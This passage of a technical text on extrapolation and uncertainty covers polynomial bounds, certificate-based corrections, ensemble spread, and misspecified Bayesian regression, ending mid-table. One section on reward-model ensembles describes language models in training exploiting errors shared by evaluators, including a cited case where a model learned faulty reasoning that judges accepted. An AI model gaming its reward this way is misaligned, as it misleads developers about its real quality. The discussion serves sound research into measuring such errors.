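The factor grows roughly as a power of the distance for a fixed degree, and exponentially with the degree at a fixed distance. At x = 3, each extra degree multiplies it by about 3.7. This is why flexible models extrapolate unstably. A model with more terms has more ways to combine them so that they nearly cancel on the training data but add up to something large elsewhere, and a good fit does not rule these combinations out.

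A model with too few terms, on the other hand, may be unable to follow the true function at all. In *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, Demanet and Townsend (2016) worked out the best compromise for analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Such functions can also take complex numbers as inputs. They assume that the true function remains analytic, and that its absolute value is at most Q, inside an ellipse in the complex plane around the interval from −1 to 1. A number ρ above 1 gives the size of the ellipse.

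As the degree M of the fitted polynomial rises, the error from having too few terms shrinks like 1/ρᴹ, while the error from inaccurate data grows exponentially. If the data are accurate to within ε and there are enough of them, the best degree is about log(Q/ε)/log ρ. The error at x is then, apart from a constant and logarithmic factors,

Q·(ε/Q)^α, where α = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1))/log ρ.

For example, with ρ = 10, Q = 1 and data accurate to a millionth, the best degree is 6 and the error at x = 2 is of the order of 0.003. One more correct digit at x = 2 requires 2.3 more digits of accuracy in the data. Demanet and Townsend prove that no other procedure can do substantially better in the worst case.

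The guarantee ends at x = (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, where α reaches zero. For 1/(1 + x²), this is at about x = 1.41, even though the graph looks smooth there. The limit arises because the formula divides by zero at the imaginary number x = i. A modeller therefore has to get ρ from knowledge of the formula or the underlying equations, because a graph of the data doesn't show it.

### Correcting a prediction with a certificate

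Partial knowledge can also improve the predictions of a model that does not use it. Hay and Sharon (2026), in *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees*, start with an anchor, which is a rough guess at the true function, and a certificate, which is a limit δ on the anchor's error in the region of interest. The true function must therefore lie within δ of the anchor. If a model's prediction is farther away than that, the method replaces it with the closest function that is within δ of the anchor.

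At the single input x = 3, the Lipschitz envelope with L = 6 corresponds to an anchor of 4 with δ = 6. If a model predicts 13, its prediction is outside the set, so the method moves it to 10 and reduces the error from 4 to 1. The least-squares line predicts 5.67, which is already inside the set, so the method leaves it unchanged.

Hay and Sharon prove that the correction never increases the error if the certificate is true. The set is convex, so moving a prediction from outside it to its nearest point brings the prediction closer to every function in the set, including the true one. If the prediction moves by Δ, the error falls by at least Δ√(Δ/(δ + Δ)) and at most Δ. Error here means the square root of the squared error integrated over the whole region, so the prediction can still get worse at individual inputs.

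A certificate can come from a physical limit or from the form of the true function. The second kind requires the true function to be a weighted sum of known functions, such as powers of x. We can then calculate κ, the largest possible ratio of the mean squared error in the new region to that in the training region. It is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of averaged products of the known functions, so we can calculate it without observations. If the training region is 0 to 2 and the new region is 2 to 4, κ is 13.9 for straight lines, which means the root-mean-square error can grow by a factor of up to 3.7. For quadratics, κ is 254 and the factor is up to 16.

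In one experiment, the only prior knowledge was that a damped oscillation never exceeds 1.2 in size. The anchor was zero everywhere, and the correction reduced the error of a degree-12 polynomial from 1.74 to 1.15. Predicting zero would have been better, because the anchor's own error is just under 0.5. The correction only moves a bad prediction to the edge of the set, and the edge can be farther from the truth than the centre is.

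Hay and Sharon tested certificates calculated from κ on the Earth's magnetic field. They fitted two degree-8 polynomials along a line from pole to pole, leaving out the area near one pole. Correcting one fit with the other's certificate cut that fit's error in the missing area by 79 percent. The field treated as true came from a standard reference model that no degree-8 polynomial reproduces exactly, so the correction helped in this test even though the theorem's assumption was false.

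Worst-case certificates are sometimes too loose to have any effect. In a test with a two-dimensional physics equation, δ was 10.1 and the prediction was already inside the set. Hay and Sharon then assumed that all combinations of the known functions with the same overall size were equally likely to be the fit's error. This gave a δ of 3.5, meant to hold with 70 percent probability, and the correction cut the error from 1.07 to 0.51. The 70 percent figure depends on this assumption, which may fail for a model that errs systematically.

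If a certificate is false, the correction can make a prediction worse. With L = 4, the envelope at x = 3 runs from 0 to 8, so the method would change a correct prediction of 9 to 8. Using several anchors can partly check for false certificates. Every true certificate's set contains the true function, so if the sets have no function in common, at least one certificate is false. But the sets can also overlap when certificates are false.

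### Error rates with many inputs

*Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) extends the analysis of analytic functions to many variables, even infinitely many. The training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in each variable, and the new inputs can lie anywhere in a larger box, between −ωᵢ and ωᵢ in the i-th variable. The true function must be analytic in all the variables together and smoother in later variables than in earlier ones. The number bᵢ measures how far the function is from being smooth in variable i, and ε sets an overall limit on how far into the complex numbers it stays analytic.

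The main condition is that

Σ bᵢ(ζᵢ^(2/p − 1) − 1) < ε, where ζᵢ = ωᵢ + √(ωᵢ² − 1)

and p is a number between 0 and 1. The factor ζᵢ is roughly what each extra degree multiplies Tₙ(ωᵢ) by, so a larger box uses up more of the budget. The terms bᵢζᵢ^(2/p − 1) must also fall off quickly enough along the list. Under these conditions, with m training examples, the largest error anywhere in the box shrinks with high probability like (m/L)^(1 − 1/p), where L is about (log m)⁴. Noise adds a separate term. For p = 1/2 the error is inversely proportional to m/L. A smaller p gives a faster rate but requires a smoother truth or a smaller box.

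The bound from Ben-David and colleagues includes a divergence between training and new inputs, which more training data cannot remove. Here, without noise, the error tends to zero even if every new input lies outside the training box. Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality". In one dimension, the error decreases exponentially inside the training box, but only as a power of m when extrapolation is kept stable. With very many input variables, the error follows a power of m even inside the box. Extrapolating a fixed distance therefore need not worsen the rate, but only because learning was already slow, not because adding variables makes extrapolation easier.

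The theorem describes how fast the error shrinks, but it doesn't give a usable bound. Its constants are unspecified, and L is so large that m/L is only 1.4 for 10,000 examples and 27 for a million. The theorem's method is also impractical because it would have to fit a vast number of candidate polynomials and keep the best.

Adcock and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with more practical methods. One test used a function of 32 inputs, with the same ω for each. Their formula predicts that halving the error takes about 110 times as much data at ω = 1.2, and that more data brings no improvement beyond ω = 1.34. An adaptive polynomial fit improved steadily even at 1.6 and 1.8, so the condition is stricter than this function needs. They also trained neural networks on a standard model of an electrical circuit with six inputs. Inside the training box, the error fell like m^−0.4, so halving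 it took about 6 times as much data. At ω = 1.3, it fell like m^−0.19, so halving it took about 38 times as much.

To rely on this result, a modeller must know that the true function is analytic well beyond the training box. Mathematicians have proved this for the solutions of many differential equations as functions of their parameters. Data can't establish it, because the true function could include one of McCormick's bumps, which are smooth but not analytic. If a material cracks beyond a certain load, for example, the error within the tested loads can keep shrinking as data accumulate while the error beyond the cracking point does not. A modeller can partly check for such problems by withholding the outermost data and seeing whether the error there keeps falling as the training set grows.

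### Predicting the other side of a phase transition

A phase transition is a sudden change in a material's behaviour, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation above a critical temperature. It may still be possible to predict one phase from data on another, because the quantity that determines the phase can vary smoothly. In a simple model of a magnet, each combination of temperature and magnetisation has a free energy, and at a given temperature the magnet settles at the magnetisation where this energy is lowest. Above the critical temperature the lowest point is at zero magnetisation, and below it there are two lowest points, one on either side of zero. The free energy itself changes smoothly with temperature.

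Wei, Zampetakis and Sous (2026), in *Extrapolation across Phase Transitions with Polynomial and Kernel Regression*, used this idea on five systems. They trained each model on one side of the transition, predicted the smooth quantity on the other side, and located the transition from the prediction. The table compares polynomials with ordinary neural networks. Its first two numeric columns give the average absolute error as a percentage of the standard deviation of the true values.

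| System | Error, polynomial | Error, network | Transition off by, polynomial | Transition off by, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 7.8% | 28.8% | 4.7% | 15.7% |
| Mixture of two liquids | 2.4% | 36.5% | 3.7% | 34.2% |
| Electron in a vibrating crystal | 3.5% | 39.5% | 0.7% | 14.9% |
| Fluid heated from below | 11.2% | 9.8% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Superconductor (measured data) | 11.9% | 23.1% | – | – |

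The networks fitted the training side very well, but far from the data their outputs flatten out or continue in a straight line. This happened to match the heated fluid, because below its transition the fluid does not move and its temperature profile does not depend on the strength of the heating.

To bound the error in advance, Wei and colleagues multiply the mean squared error in the training region by κ, the same ratio Hay and Sharon use. They compare this bound with an older one that uses only the volumes of the two regions. For a degree-8 polynomial and two adjoining regions of equal size, the older bound on the growth in squared error is a factor of about 2 × 10²⁴. The κ bound was many orders of magnitude lower and still exceeded the measured growth at every training-set size.

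The theorem doesn't fully explain that success, because it requires the difference between truth and model to belong to the chosen class of functions. Wei and colleagues say that the magnet is the only case in which the class contains the truth exactly. But their formula for the magnet divides by the temperature, so no polynomial reproduces it exactly either. They also add a small constant to one of the matrices to keep the calculation of κ stable. This lowers the computed κ, because it gives less weight to functions that nearly vanish on the training side, which can grow the most outside it.

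As the training region moved away from the transition, both κ and the measured growth in error rose roughly as a power of the distance, as expected from the Chebyshev factors for polynomials of a fixed degree. Wei and colleagues prove a similar bound for sums of cosines with fixed frequencies, used as a stand-in for kernel methods. Cosines are bounded, so a sum of them can be much larger outside the training region only if its terms nearly cancel inside. The growth therefore has a bound that doesn't depend on distance, though it can be extremely high.

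The user has to choose the class of functions beforehand. Wei and colleagues fixed the polynomial's degree in advance for three of the five systems, partly on physical grounds. For the electron they chose degree 4, the lowest that allows the energy's minimum to split in two. A few measurements from the other phase are a poor check on the resulting error. For the magnet, an estimate from 20 random points was usually less than half the true mean squared error. The variance that a Gaussian process reports was also too small, by a factor of about ten for the magnet and about five for the superconductor.

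The bound can be far too low if the assumed class of functions is too small. Suppose we assume a quadratic and use κ = 254 to go from the region 0 to 2 to the region 2 to 4, but the true function also contains the term c·x(x − 1)(x − 2). If the model's only error is missing this term, its squared error grows by a factor of 1,471 between the two regions, nearly six times κ, however small c is.

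## Estimating error from disagreement among models

Every bound so far has needed a numerical assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant or the degree of a polynomial. Ensembles seem to avoid this, because the modeller trains several slightly different models and uses the spread of their predictions to estimate the error. This works with any kind of model and needs no theory about the true function, but the spread reveals only errors that differ between models.

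### How to make the models differ

There are five common ways to create the variation.

- **Bootstrap:** draw a new training set of the same size at random from the original, allowing repeats, and train a separate model on each such set.
- **Random initialisation:** train every model on the same data but start from different random parameters, usually with the examples in a different order. The result is a deep ensemble.
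- **Dropout:** train one network and switch off a random share of its neurons at each prediction, so that repeated predictions differ.
- **Snapshots:** save copies of one network at intervals late in its training.
- **Mixed architectures:** combine models with different designs, sometimes from different research groups.

The first two require a full training run for each network, and many deep ensembles have only five. Dropout and snapshots need a single run, but their members tend to be more alike. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that networks with different starting points usually end up in separate regions of parameter space that fit the data about equally well, whereas dropout and snapshots mostly stay within one region. Sharing parameters can remove nearly all the variation. BatchEnsemble saves compute by giving each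 member only a small adjustment to a common set of parameters, and its members behave almost like a single model.

In the running dataset, the spread among models depends heavily on how they are made to differ. The bootstrap has 27 equally likely ways to draw three points from three. Six contain every point and give the least-squares line. Another 18 contain two different points and give the line through those two. The last three repeat a single point and do not determine a line. Random initialisation, by contrast, produces no spread, because only one line minimises the squared error. A hundred lines trained from different starting points would all predict 5.67 at x = 3, which is wrong by 3.33.

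### From spread to interval

The usual interval is the ensemble's mean prediction plus or minus two standard deviations of its members' predictions. It would contain the true value about 95 percent of the time if the errors of the mean were normally distributed around zero with that same standard deviation, but training does not ensure this.

A small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, studied neural networks that replace slow engineering simulations. They note that the estimated standard deviation has a relative error of about 1/√(2(M − 1)) for M members with independent normal scatter. The error is about 35 percent with five members and 7 percent with 100.

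If a quantity combines many predictions, the modeller should calculate it for each member of the ensemble and then take the spread of the results. A car's drag, for example, depends on the air pressure and friction over its whole surface. When Tangsali's team calculated drag separately for each member, the standard deviation of the results differed by a factor of 15 to 22 from the one they got by treating errors at different points as independent.

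### What the spread leaves out

Suppose the prediction of member m is

gₘ(x) = f(x) + b(x) + uₘ(x),

where f is the truth, b is an error that all the members share, and uₘ is the member's own error. Let the own errors be independent, with mean zero and variance v. Averaging M members leaves b unchanged and partly cancels the own errors, so the expected squared error of the ensemble mean is

b² + v/M.

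The difference between a member's prediction and the ensemble mean is uₘ minus the average of all the members' own errors, because the shared error b cancels. The expected variance of the predictions is therefore v, whatever the value of b. Adding members reduces v/M but does not change b².

We can see this in the three lines that each omit one point of the running dataset.

| | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
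| Line without the point at x = 0 | 7 | 28 |
| Line without the point at x = 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Line without the point at x = 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Mean | 5.33 | 19.33 |
| Standard deviation | 2.1 | 9.0 |
| *True value* | *9* | *100* |
| Error of the mean | 3.67 | 80.67 |
| Error in standard deviations | 1.8 | 8.9 |

At x = 3, the interval of two standard deviations runs from 1.2 to 9.5 and just contains the true value. At x = 10, it runs from 1.3 to 37.4 and falls far short of the true value. The standard deviation at any x is √((x − 1)² + 1/3), while the error of the mean beyond the data is (x − 1)² − 1/3. The spread therefore grows roughly in proportion to the distance from x = 1, while the error grows roughly with the square of that distance. An interval of two standard deviations fails beyond about x = 3.2, and one of ten fails beyond about x = 11. All three members are straight lines, so their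 disagreement contains no information about the curvature they lack.

Real ensembles also have errors that are partly shared, which we can describe by a correlation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, consider J models whose errors have equal variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean's error is then

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

so the ensemble is worth J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of models is worth more than 2.

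They also prove that no analysis of the predictions alone can recover the shared error. If we add any function h to the truth and subtract it from every member's error, all the predictions stay the same. The same reasoning applies to the hidden term c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), which no observation at x = 0, 1 or 2 can detect.

Agreement among models can also be misleading inside a gap in the data. In *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019) trained 20 networks on a noisy sine curve with inputs from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2. The networks disagreed most beyond the two ends of this range and agreed more closely between 0 and 1, where they also had no data.

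### Carbon crystals under compression

*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of how spread behaves far from the training data. Its dataset held 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick). Most were snapshots of simulations at 300 to 900 kelvin. The energies and forces came from density functional theory (DFT), a standard quantum-mechanical approximation.

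Kurniawan's team trained networks with three hidden layers on 90 percent of the arrangements and built four ensembles of 100 models each. The bootstrap resampled whole arrangements, dropout switched off 10 percent of the neurons, and the snapshot ensemble saved a model every 100 passes through the data. On the held-back arrangements, the four ensembles had similar root-mean-square errors.

| Ensemble | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV per ångström) |
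|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 9.2 | 3.4 |
| Dropout | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Random initialisation | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Snapshots | 7.2 | 5.5 |

The average spread was also about the same size as the average error. The bootstrap's spread correlated best with the error but was often too small, especially for forces. This is probably because successive frames of a simulation are so similar that leaving some out changes little. Dropout's average spread matched or exceeded the average error. Random initialisation and snapshots gave nearly identical results, even though all the snapshots came from one training run. Kurniawan and colleagues concluded that these tests could not identify a best method.

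They then calculated two properties that depend on arrangements of atoms less like those in the training data. The first was the cold curve, which gives a crystal's energy at absolute zero as it is compressed or stretched. They changed the spacing of the atoms by up to 10 percent in each direction and compared the predicted energies with those from DFT. The second was the phonon spectrum, the frequencies at which the crystal can vibrate.

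For graphene and graphite near their normal spacing, the DFT energies lay within one standard deviation of the mean. Under strong compression or stretching, the predictions diverged from DFT, and the spread often grew too slowly to cover the error. For diamond, most DFT energies lay outside the one-standard-deviation band. As the crystal stretched, the predicted energy levelled off when it should have risen, and the spread stayed small. The true phonon frequencies were mostly within the bands for graphene and graphite, but the predictions for diamond were so far off that even wide bands did not contain the true values.

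The diamond arrangements from the cold curve barely overlapped with the training data, even though the training set included 759 arrangements of diamond. Strongly compressed graphene and graphite lay outside the training data. The team found this by comparing the surroundings of individual atoms, using two combined features that captured 98 percent of the variation in the training data.

This accounts for the large errors, but the spread behaved more strangely. As the crystals moved away from the training data, the spread at first rose more slowly than the error, then levelled off or even fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four ensembles and all three materials, although graphene and graphite showed it only when compressed or stretched by up to 20 percent. SchNet, a graph neural network trained on the same data, was also overconfident, and in some cases its spread levelled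 off too. A small spread could therefore mean that the input was either close to the training data or very far from it.

### Why the spread might fall

Kurniawan and colleagues suspected the networks' activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Far from the data, its outputs may all sit at these limits and stop changing with the input. The limits also cap the size of each network's prediction, so the spread among predictions must eventually stop growing even if the true energy does not.

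The evidence was mixed. For graphene compressed to a lattice spacing of 2.0 ångströms, where the spread was small, the final activations were at their limits. At 2.3 ångströms, where the spread was larger, they were more varied. But near the normal spacing, well inside the training data, many were also at their limits. Kurniawan and colleagues concluded that saturation does not fully explain the fall in spread, and suggested testing other activation functions. They also raised, but left open, the possibility that the training data contain too little information about extreme arrangements to make the members differ meaningfully there.

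Raising the dropout rate helped only partly. It widened the bands for stretched diamond but made little difference under compression. At a rate of 80 percent, the network could no longer learn the task and predicted almost the same energy everywhere.

### Ten crash models with the same mistake

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) shows the shared error more directly. Chavare ran 90 simulations of a steel car bumper beam hitting a barrier, varying the thickness of two parts. Ten networks with different random starting points were trained on 85 of the simulations. Chavare used the other five to test how well the ensemble predicted the movement of one point on the beam over 101 time steps.

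The intervals of two standard deviations should have covered about 95 percent of the true positions. They covered 42 percent on average.

| Test run | Coverage | Average width of the interval (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5% | 2.4 |
| 37 | 6% | 3.7 |
| 83 | 65% | 10.0 |
| 5 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 33 | 67% | 11.1 |

Nine of the ten networks had test errors between 2.45 and 2.50 percent. In runs 16 and 37, these nine predicted nearly the same, slightly wrong path, so the true path lay outside the interval at nearly every step. The tenth network had trained badly and had a test error of 6.7 percent. Its predictions widened the intervals in the other three runs, which raised their coverage.

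Chavare also tested dropout with rates that the network learned during training. The dropout intervals covered every true position in all five runs, but their average width was 13.8 mm, nearly twice that of the ensemble's intervals. The mean prediction had an error of 4.5 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the ensemble. This is weak evidence that dropout is safer, because there were only five crashes and successive positions in one crash are closely related. Tangsali and colleagues compared the same two methods on car aerodynamics, with a similar network, and found that the ensemble had better coverage. On cars of the same body style as the training data, intervals meant to cover 95 percent of true values covered 51 percent with dropout and 68 percent with a five-member ensemble, before any correction.

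Five of the bumper simulations are also only a mild test of extrapolation, because they came from the same sampling plan as the training runs. An ensemble can evidently miss an error its members share even when it isn't extrapolating very far. Chavare recommends treating the ensemble's interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty, as Pastore and Carnini did for their nuclear models.

### What ensembles do well

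Ensembles are much better at ranking predictions by risk than at estimating the size of the error. Tangsali and colleagues trained their aerodynamics ensemble only on fastback cars and tested it on two other body styles. In every style, errors tended to be larger at places on the car's surface where the models' predictions were more spread out, with a rank correlation of about 0.55 (1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation).

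The ensemble also recognised the more unusual cars. An estate car had a larger average spread than a fastback in 88 percent of random pairs, a better result than for the other methods in the comparison. For notchbacks, which resemble fastbacks more closely, the figure was 56 percent, little better than chance. The size of the spread still lagged behind the error. From fastbacks to estates, the pressure error rose by 35 percent and the spread by only 11 percent. (Recalibration on separate fastbacks, which multiplies every interval by a constant, did bring coverage close to 95 percent for all three styles.)

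Wimer, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Benchmarking the performance of uncertainty quantification methods for neural network-based interatomic potentials*. They searched hundreds of network settings for each chemical element and made an ensemble of the ten best models. Its uncertainty estimates for energies were consistently among the closest to the true errors, but it tended to underestimate force errors for all six elements in their first dataset.

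A second dataset contained 17 kinds of carbon structure, some with very few examples. The ensemble still underestimated most errors. Rival methods, in which a single network predicts its own error bar, overestimated them, often by a larger amount. Their overestimates were large for rare structures. For a conservative bound, overestimating is better than underestimating, but such a network is not guaranteed to overestimate errors farther from the data.

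*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) gives a statistical explanation of why training classifiers from different random starting points can help estimate their error. The paper proves that, with enough data, a bootstrap estimate approaches the uncertainty that a full Bayesian calculation would give. It then splits that estimate into a part caused by resampling the data and a part caused by randomness in training.

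To measure the two parts, they trained an ensemble on each of many bootstrap datasets, which took hundreds of networks for most tasks. On average, the part from resampling was 11 percent as large as the part from training randomness for small photographs, 30 percent for the larger ImageNet collection, 37 percent for news articles and 66 percent for images of skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble captured most of the training part, which was the larger of the two. Its estimates were 84 to 98 percent as large as that part and ranked cases in almost the same order.

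The proof assumes that some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities, which Jain and Bates acknowledge is doubtful for neural networks. This assumption rules out misspecification, so the result does not cover an error that every member makes because the model has the wrong form, such as the curvature that all three lines miss.

### Combining different kinds of model

Combining models with different functional forms can reveal some of the errors that models of the same form share. For the running dataset, we could combine the least-squares line, the parabola x² and the exponential 4^(x−1), which all come within 0.67 of every observation. At x = 3 they predict 5.67, 9 and 16, so their range contains the true value. At x = 10 the range is 19.67 to 262,144, which is too wide to be a useful interval but correctly shows that the prediction depends on the choice of formula. The range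 is not a bound, because a true function with another form could lie outside it.

In *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to large pretrained interatomic potentials that cover most chemical elements. Training several such models from scratch would take too much computation, so they combined 11 that other groups had published. For each arrangement of atoms, they found the atom on which each model's force differed most from the ensemble average. They combined these largest differences in a root-mean-square, giving more weight to the more accurate models.

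On a test set of more than a million arrangements, this measure of disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true force error and was close to it in size without any correction. With equal weights, the highest correlation was 0.82, reached with six models. On other datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.82 for a mixed group that included carbon and battery materials to 0.92 for metals and alloys, with inorganic compounds at 0.88. The measure also worked on 113 extreme arrangements of tungsten, many with atoms pushed very close together. Most had both high disagreement and large errors, whereas in the carbon study the spread fell.

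However, a score with a high rank correlation can still be unsafe. The confidence score built into Orb, one of the pretrained models, also had a correlation of 0.87, but errors at the same confidence level could differ by a factor of 100, and some arrangements with moderate confidence had catastrophic errors. The ensemble's errors stayed much closer to its estimates.

Carbon was again the exception, as its error stayed high even among the arrangements on which the models agreed best. The test also could not detect errors in the DFT approximation itself, because all 11 models imitate DFT and Liu and colleagues measured error against DFT.

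Models with different designs do not always disagree by much either. In the tungsten experiments by Shuang and colleagues, an ensemble flagged fewer unfamiliar atomic arrangements than the D-optimality grade, which needs only one model.

### When an optimiser looks for the shared error

Reward models are a harder test for an ensemble. A reward model scores an AI system's answers during training, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the system can learn to produce it. This is the optimiser's curse again, with an enormous number of options. Afrin and Shihab recount that by 2023 researchers had found that averaging several reward models often reduces the problem, particularly if the models differ before they are trained to score answers. The same studies found that the system could still exploit errors shared by all the models.

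Afrin and Shihab calculate how much remains. Suppose a search picks whichever of K answers has the highest average score. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of the chosen answer is at most

√(2v ln K),

where v is the variance of the average score's error. (A constant error that affects every answer to the same question adds to this.) The table applies the formula to 1,000 answers and reward models whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1.

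| Number of reward models | Bound with independent errors | Bound with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

When the models' errors are correlated, going from ten models to 100 makes almost no difference. The formula also assumes that errors do not grow on the answers the search finds. If each new answer depends on earlier scores, this assumption must hold at every step, and it becomes less plausible as the answers move away from those used to check the reward models.

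*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with an ensemble of n unbiased reward models, the expected true reward approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√n. But developers often make all the models in an ensemble from the same base model, and averaging cannot remove the mistakes these models share.

In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve school mathematics problems using only the judgements of other models. Replacing a single evaluator with an ensemble made the reward smoother, and accuracy improved at first. Later in training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had found patterns of faulty reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

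To measure an error shared by the whole ensemble, a developer needs an outside standard of quality. A common choice is a stronger judge, but Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in that judge look exactly like a shared error. Using two standards with independent errors solves this, because only the ensemble's shared error appears in the comparison with both. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing very different standards, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge.

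### A procedure for using an ensemble

1. List what could be wrong and vary each item. If the data might be unrepresentative, resample them, keeping related examples together. If the training might have been lucky, change the random start. If the formula might be wrong, include models with different forms or input features. For misspecified models, the members can also be parameter settings that each match a different data point.

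2. Keep members that disagree, provided they fit the data acceptably. A model that fits about as well as the others and predicts something different is evidence that the data do not settle the question.

3. Calculate the range as well as the standard deviation. Suppose nine members predict 0 and the tenth predicts 10. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 3, so the usual interval runs from about −5 to 7 and excludes the tenth member's prediction. In a small ensemble without such an outlier, the range is often the narrower of the two. For ten members with normal scatter, it averages 3.1 standard deviations, while the usual interval spans 4. The cautious choice is to use whichever limit is farther out on each side.

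4. Measure the distance from the training data separately. If the spread is small and the distance is large, ignore the spread, since it may have levelled off or fallen as it did for compressed carbon.

5. Never read agreement as proof. Look for what the members have in common, such as their data, their form or the theory that supplied the training values, and obtain a few true values in the region of interest if possible. For the three lines, one observation at x = 3 would be enough. The true value of 9 is higher than all three predictions, so every line is wrong in the same direction.

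## Bounding error when no parameter setting fits all the data

Standard Bayesian regression handles misspecification, such as fitting straight lines to a curve, even worse than an ensemble does. Swinburne and Perez's method keeps the parameters uncertain enough to account for the misfit at every training point. Its bounds are good for new cases that resemble the training data but can still fail beyond that data.

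### Why Bayesian regression becomes overconfident

Bayesian regression starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses which parameter settings are plausible before any data arrive. It then reweights each setting by how probable that setting makes the data. The result is the posterior. For N observations with normal noise of standard deviation ε, the weight of a setting θ is proportional to

prior(θ) × exp(−N·MSE(θ)/(2ε²)),

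where MSE(θ) is the mean squared error of that setting on the data. Because N is in the exponent, small differences in fit become enormous differences in weight. Suppose ε is 0.3 and one line has a mean squared error 0.01 higher than the best line's. If both have the same prior weight, 100 observations make the worse line about 260 times less probable than the best one, and 1,000 observations make it more than 10²⁴ times less probable. Nearly all the weight ends up on the best line, even if that line fits badly.

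The best-fitting line for a large number of observations of y = x² between 0 and 2 is y = −2/3 + 2x, and its typical misfit is 0.3. If we treat the misfit as noise, the standard deviation of the line's height at x = 3 is about 1.07/√N. That is 0.11 with 100 observations and 0.011 with 10,000, while the true error stays at 3.67. Parameter uncertainty also understates the error within the range of the data. At x = 1 the line misses by 0.33, but the standard deviation there is 0.003 with 10,000 observations.

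Most software adds the estimated noise back when it predicts a new observation. The two-standard-deviation interval then extends about 0.6 on either side of the line and covers the truth at 96 percent of inputs between 0 and 2. But it is almost the same width at x = 3, because the calculation treats a systematic error as random scatter of constant size.

Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, explains why the posterior is a poor choice for prediction when the model is wrong. With enough data, the posterior minimises the average penalty of individual parameter settings, but a forecaster who averages over settings needs the averaged prediction to have a low penalty. Suppose the output is −1 half the time and +1 half the time, and the model is a narrow normal distribution with an adjustable centre. The best single centre is 0, although the output is never near 0. Putting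 half the weight on a centre of −1 and half on +1 would give an excellent averaged prediction, but each of those centres is badly wrong on half the data, so the posterior concentrates on 0.

Masegosa proves that the two goals agree only if the best single setting predicts at least as well as every average of settings. Masegosa's remedy is an extra term that favours disagreement among the settings. When Swinburne and Perez tried this approach on data with almost no noise, the optimisation became unstable.

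### Covering every training point

Swinburne and Perez designed their method for outputs that are nearly noise-free, such as the results of quantum-mechanical calculations. For each training input xᵢ with output yᵢ, they define the pointwise optimal parameter set (POPS) as all the settings that reproduce that one point exactly:

Pᵢ = {θ : g(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ}.

The line a + bx passes through the observation (1, 1) when a + b = 1, so this observation's set contains every pair (a, b) with that sum. If the model is misspecified, no parameter setting belongs to every observation's set.

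The covering condition requires a distribution over the parameters to give some weight to every one of these sets. To see why, suppose the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the averaged prediction gives to the true output, leaving out a term that depends only on the noise. If every setting with weight misses a point by at least d, the penalty there is at least d²/(2ε²). The least-squares line for the running dataset misses (1, 1) by 0.67, so its penalty there is 22 when ε is 0.1 and 2,222 when ε is 0.01. If 1 percent of the weight went to lines through that point, the penalty would be at most 4.6 at any noise level.

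Formally, if π(θ) is the density of the distribution, the condition is

minᵢ max{π(θ) : θ in Pᵢ} > exp(−c/ε²) as ε → 0, for every c > 0.

The ordinary posterior does not meet this condition, because its density away from the best fit falls at exactly this rate. A distribution that meets the condition gives a range of predictions that covers every training output. The theory extends this coverage to all inputs that the training distribution can produce, but not to others.

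An overly wide distribution would also meet the condition. To keep the distribution narrow, Swinburne and Perez take from each set only the setting with the lowest squared error over the whole training set. This gives one fit per training point, each as close to the least-squares solution as its point allows.

### One correction per point

For a linear model, we can calculate all these fits without retraining. Let θ̂ be the least-squares parameters, rᵢ the error yᵢ − φᵢᵀθ̂ at point i, A the matrix (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ and hᵢ = φᵢᵀAφᵢ the leverage. The fit for point i is

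θᵢ = θ̂ + (rᵢ/hᵢ)·Aφᵢ.

This is a rank-one update, a correction along a single direction. It changes the prediction at xᵢ by rᵢ, so the new fit passes through the point. Of all the corrections that do this, it raises the total squared error the least, by rᵢ²/hᵢ.

For the middle point of the running dataset, the error is −2/3 and the leverage is 1/3, so rᵢ/hᵢ is −2. Since Aφᵢ is (1/3, 0), the correction lowers the intercept by 2/3 without changing the slope. The three fits are as follows.

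| Fit | Passes through | At x = 0 | At x = 1 | At x = 2 | At x = 3 | At x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.4 | 18 |
| −1 + 2x | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 19 |
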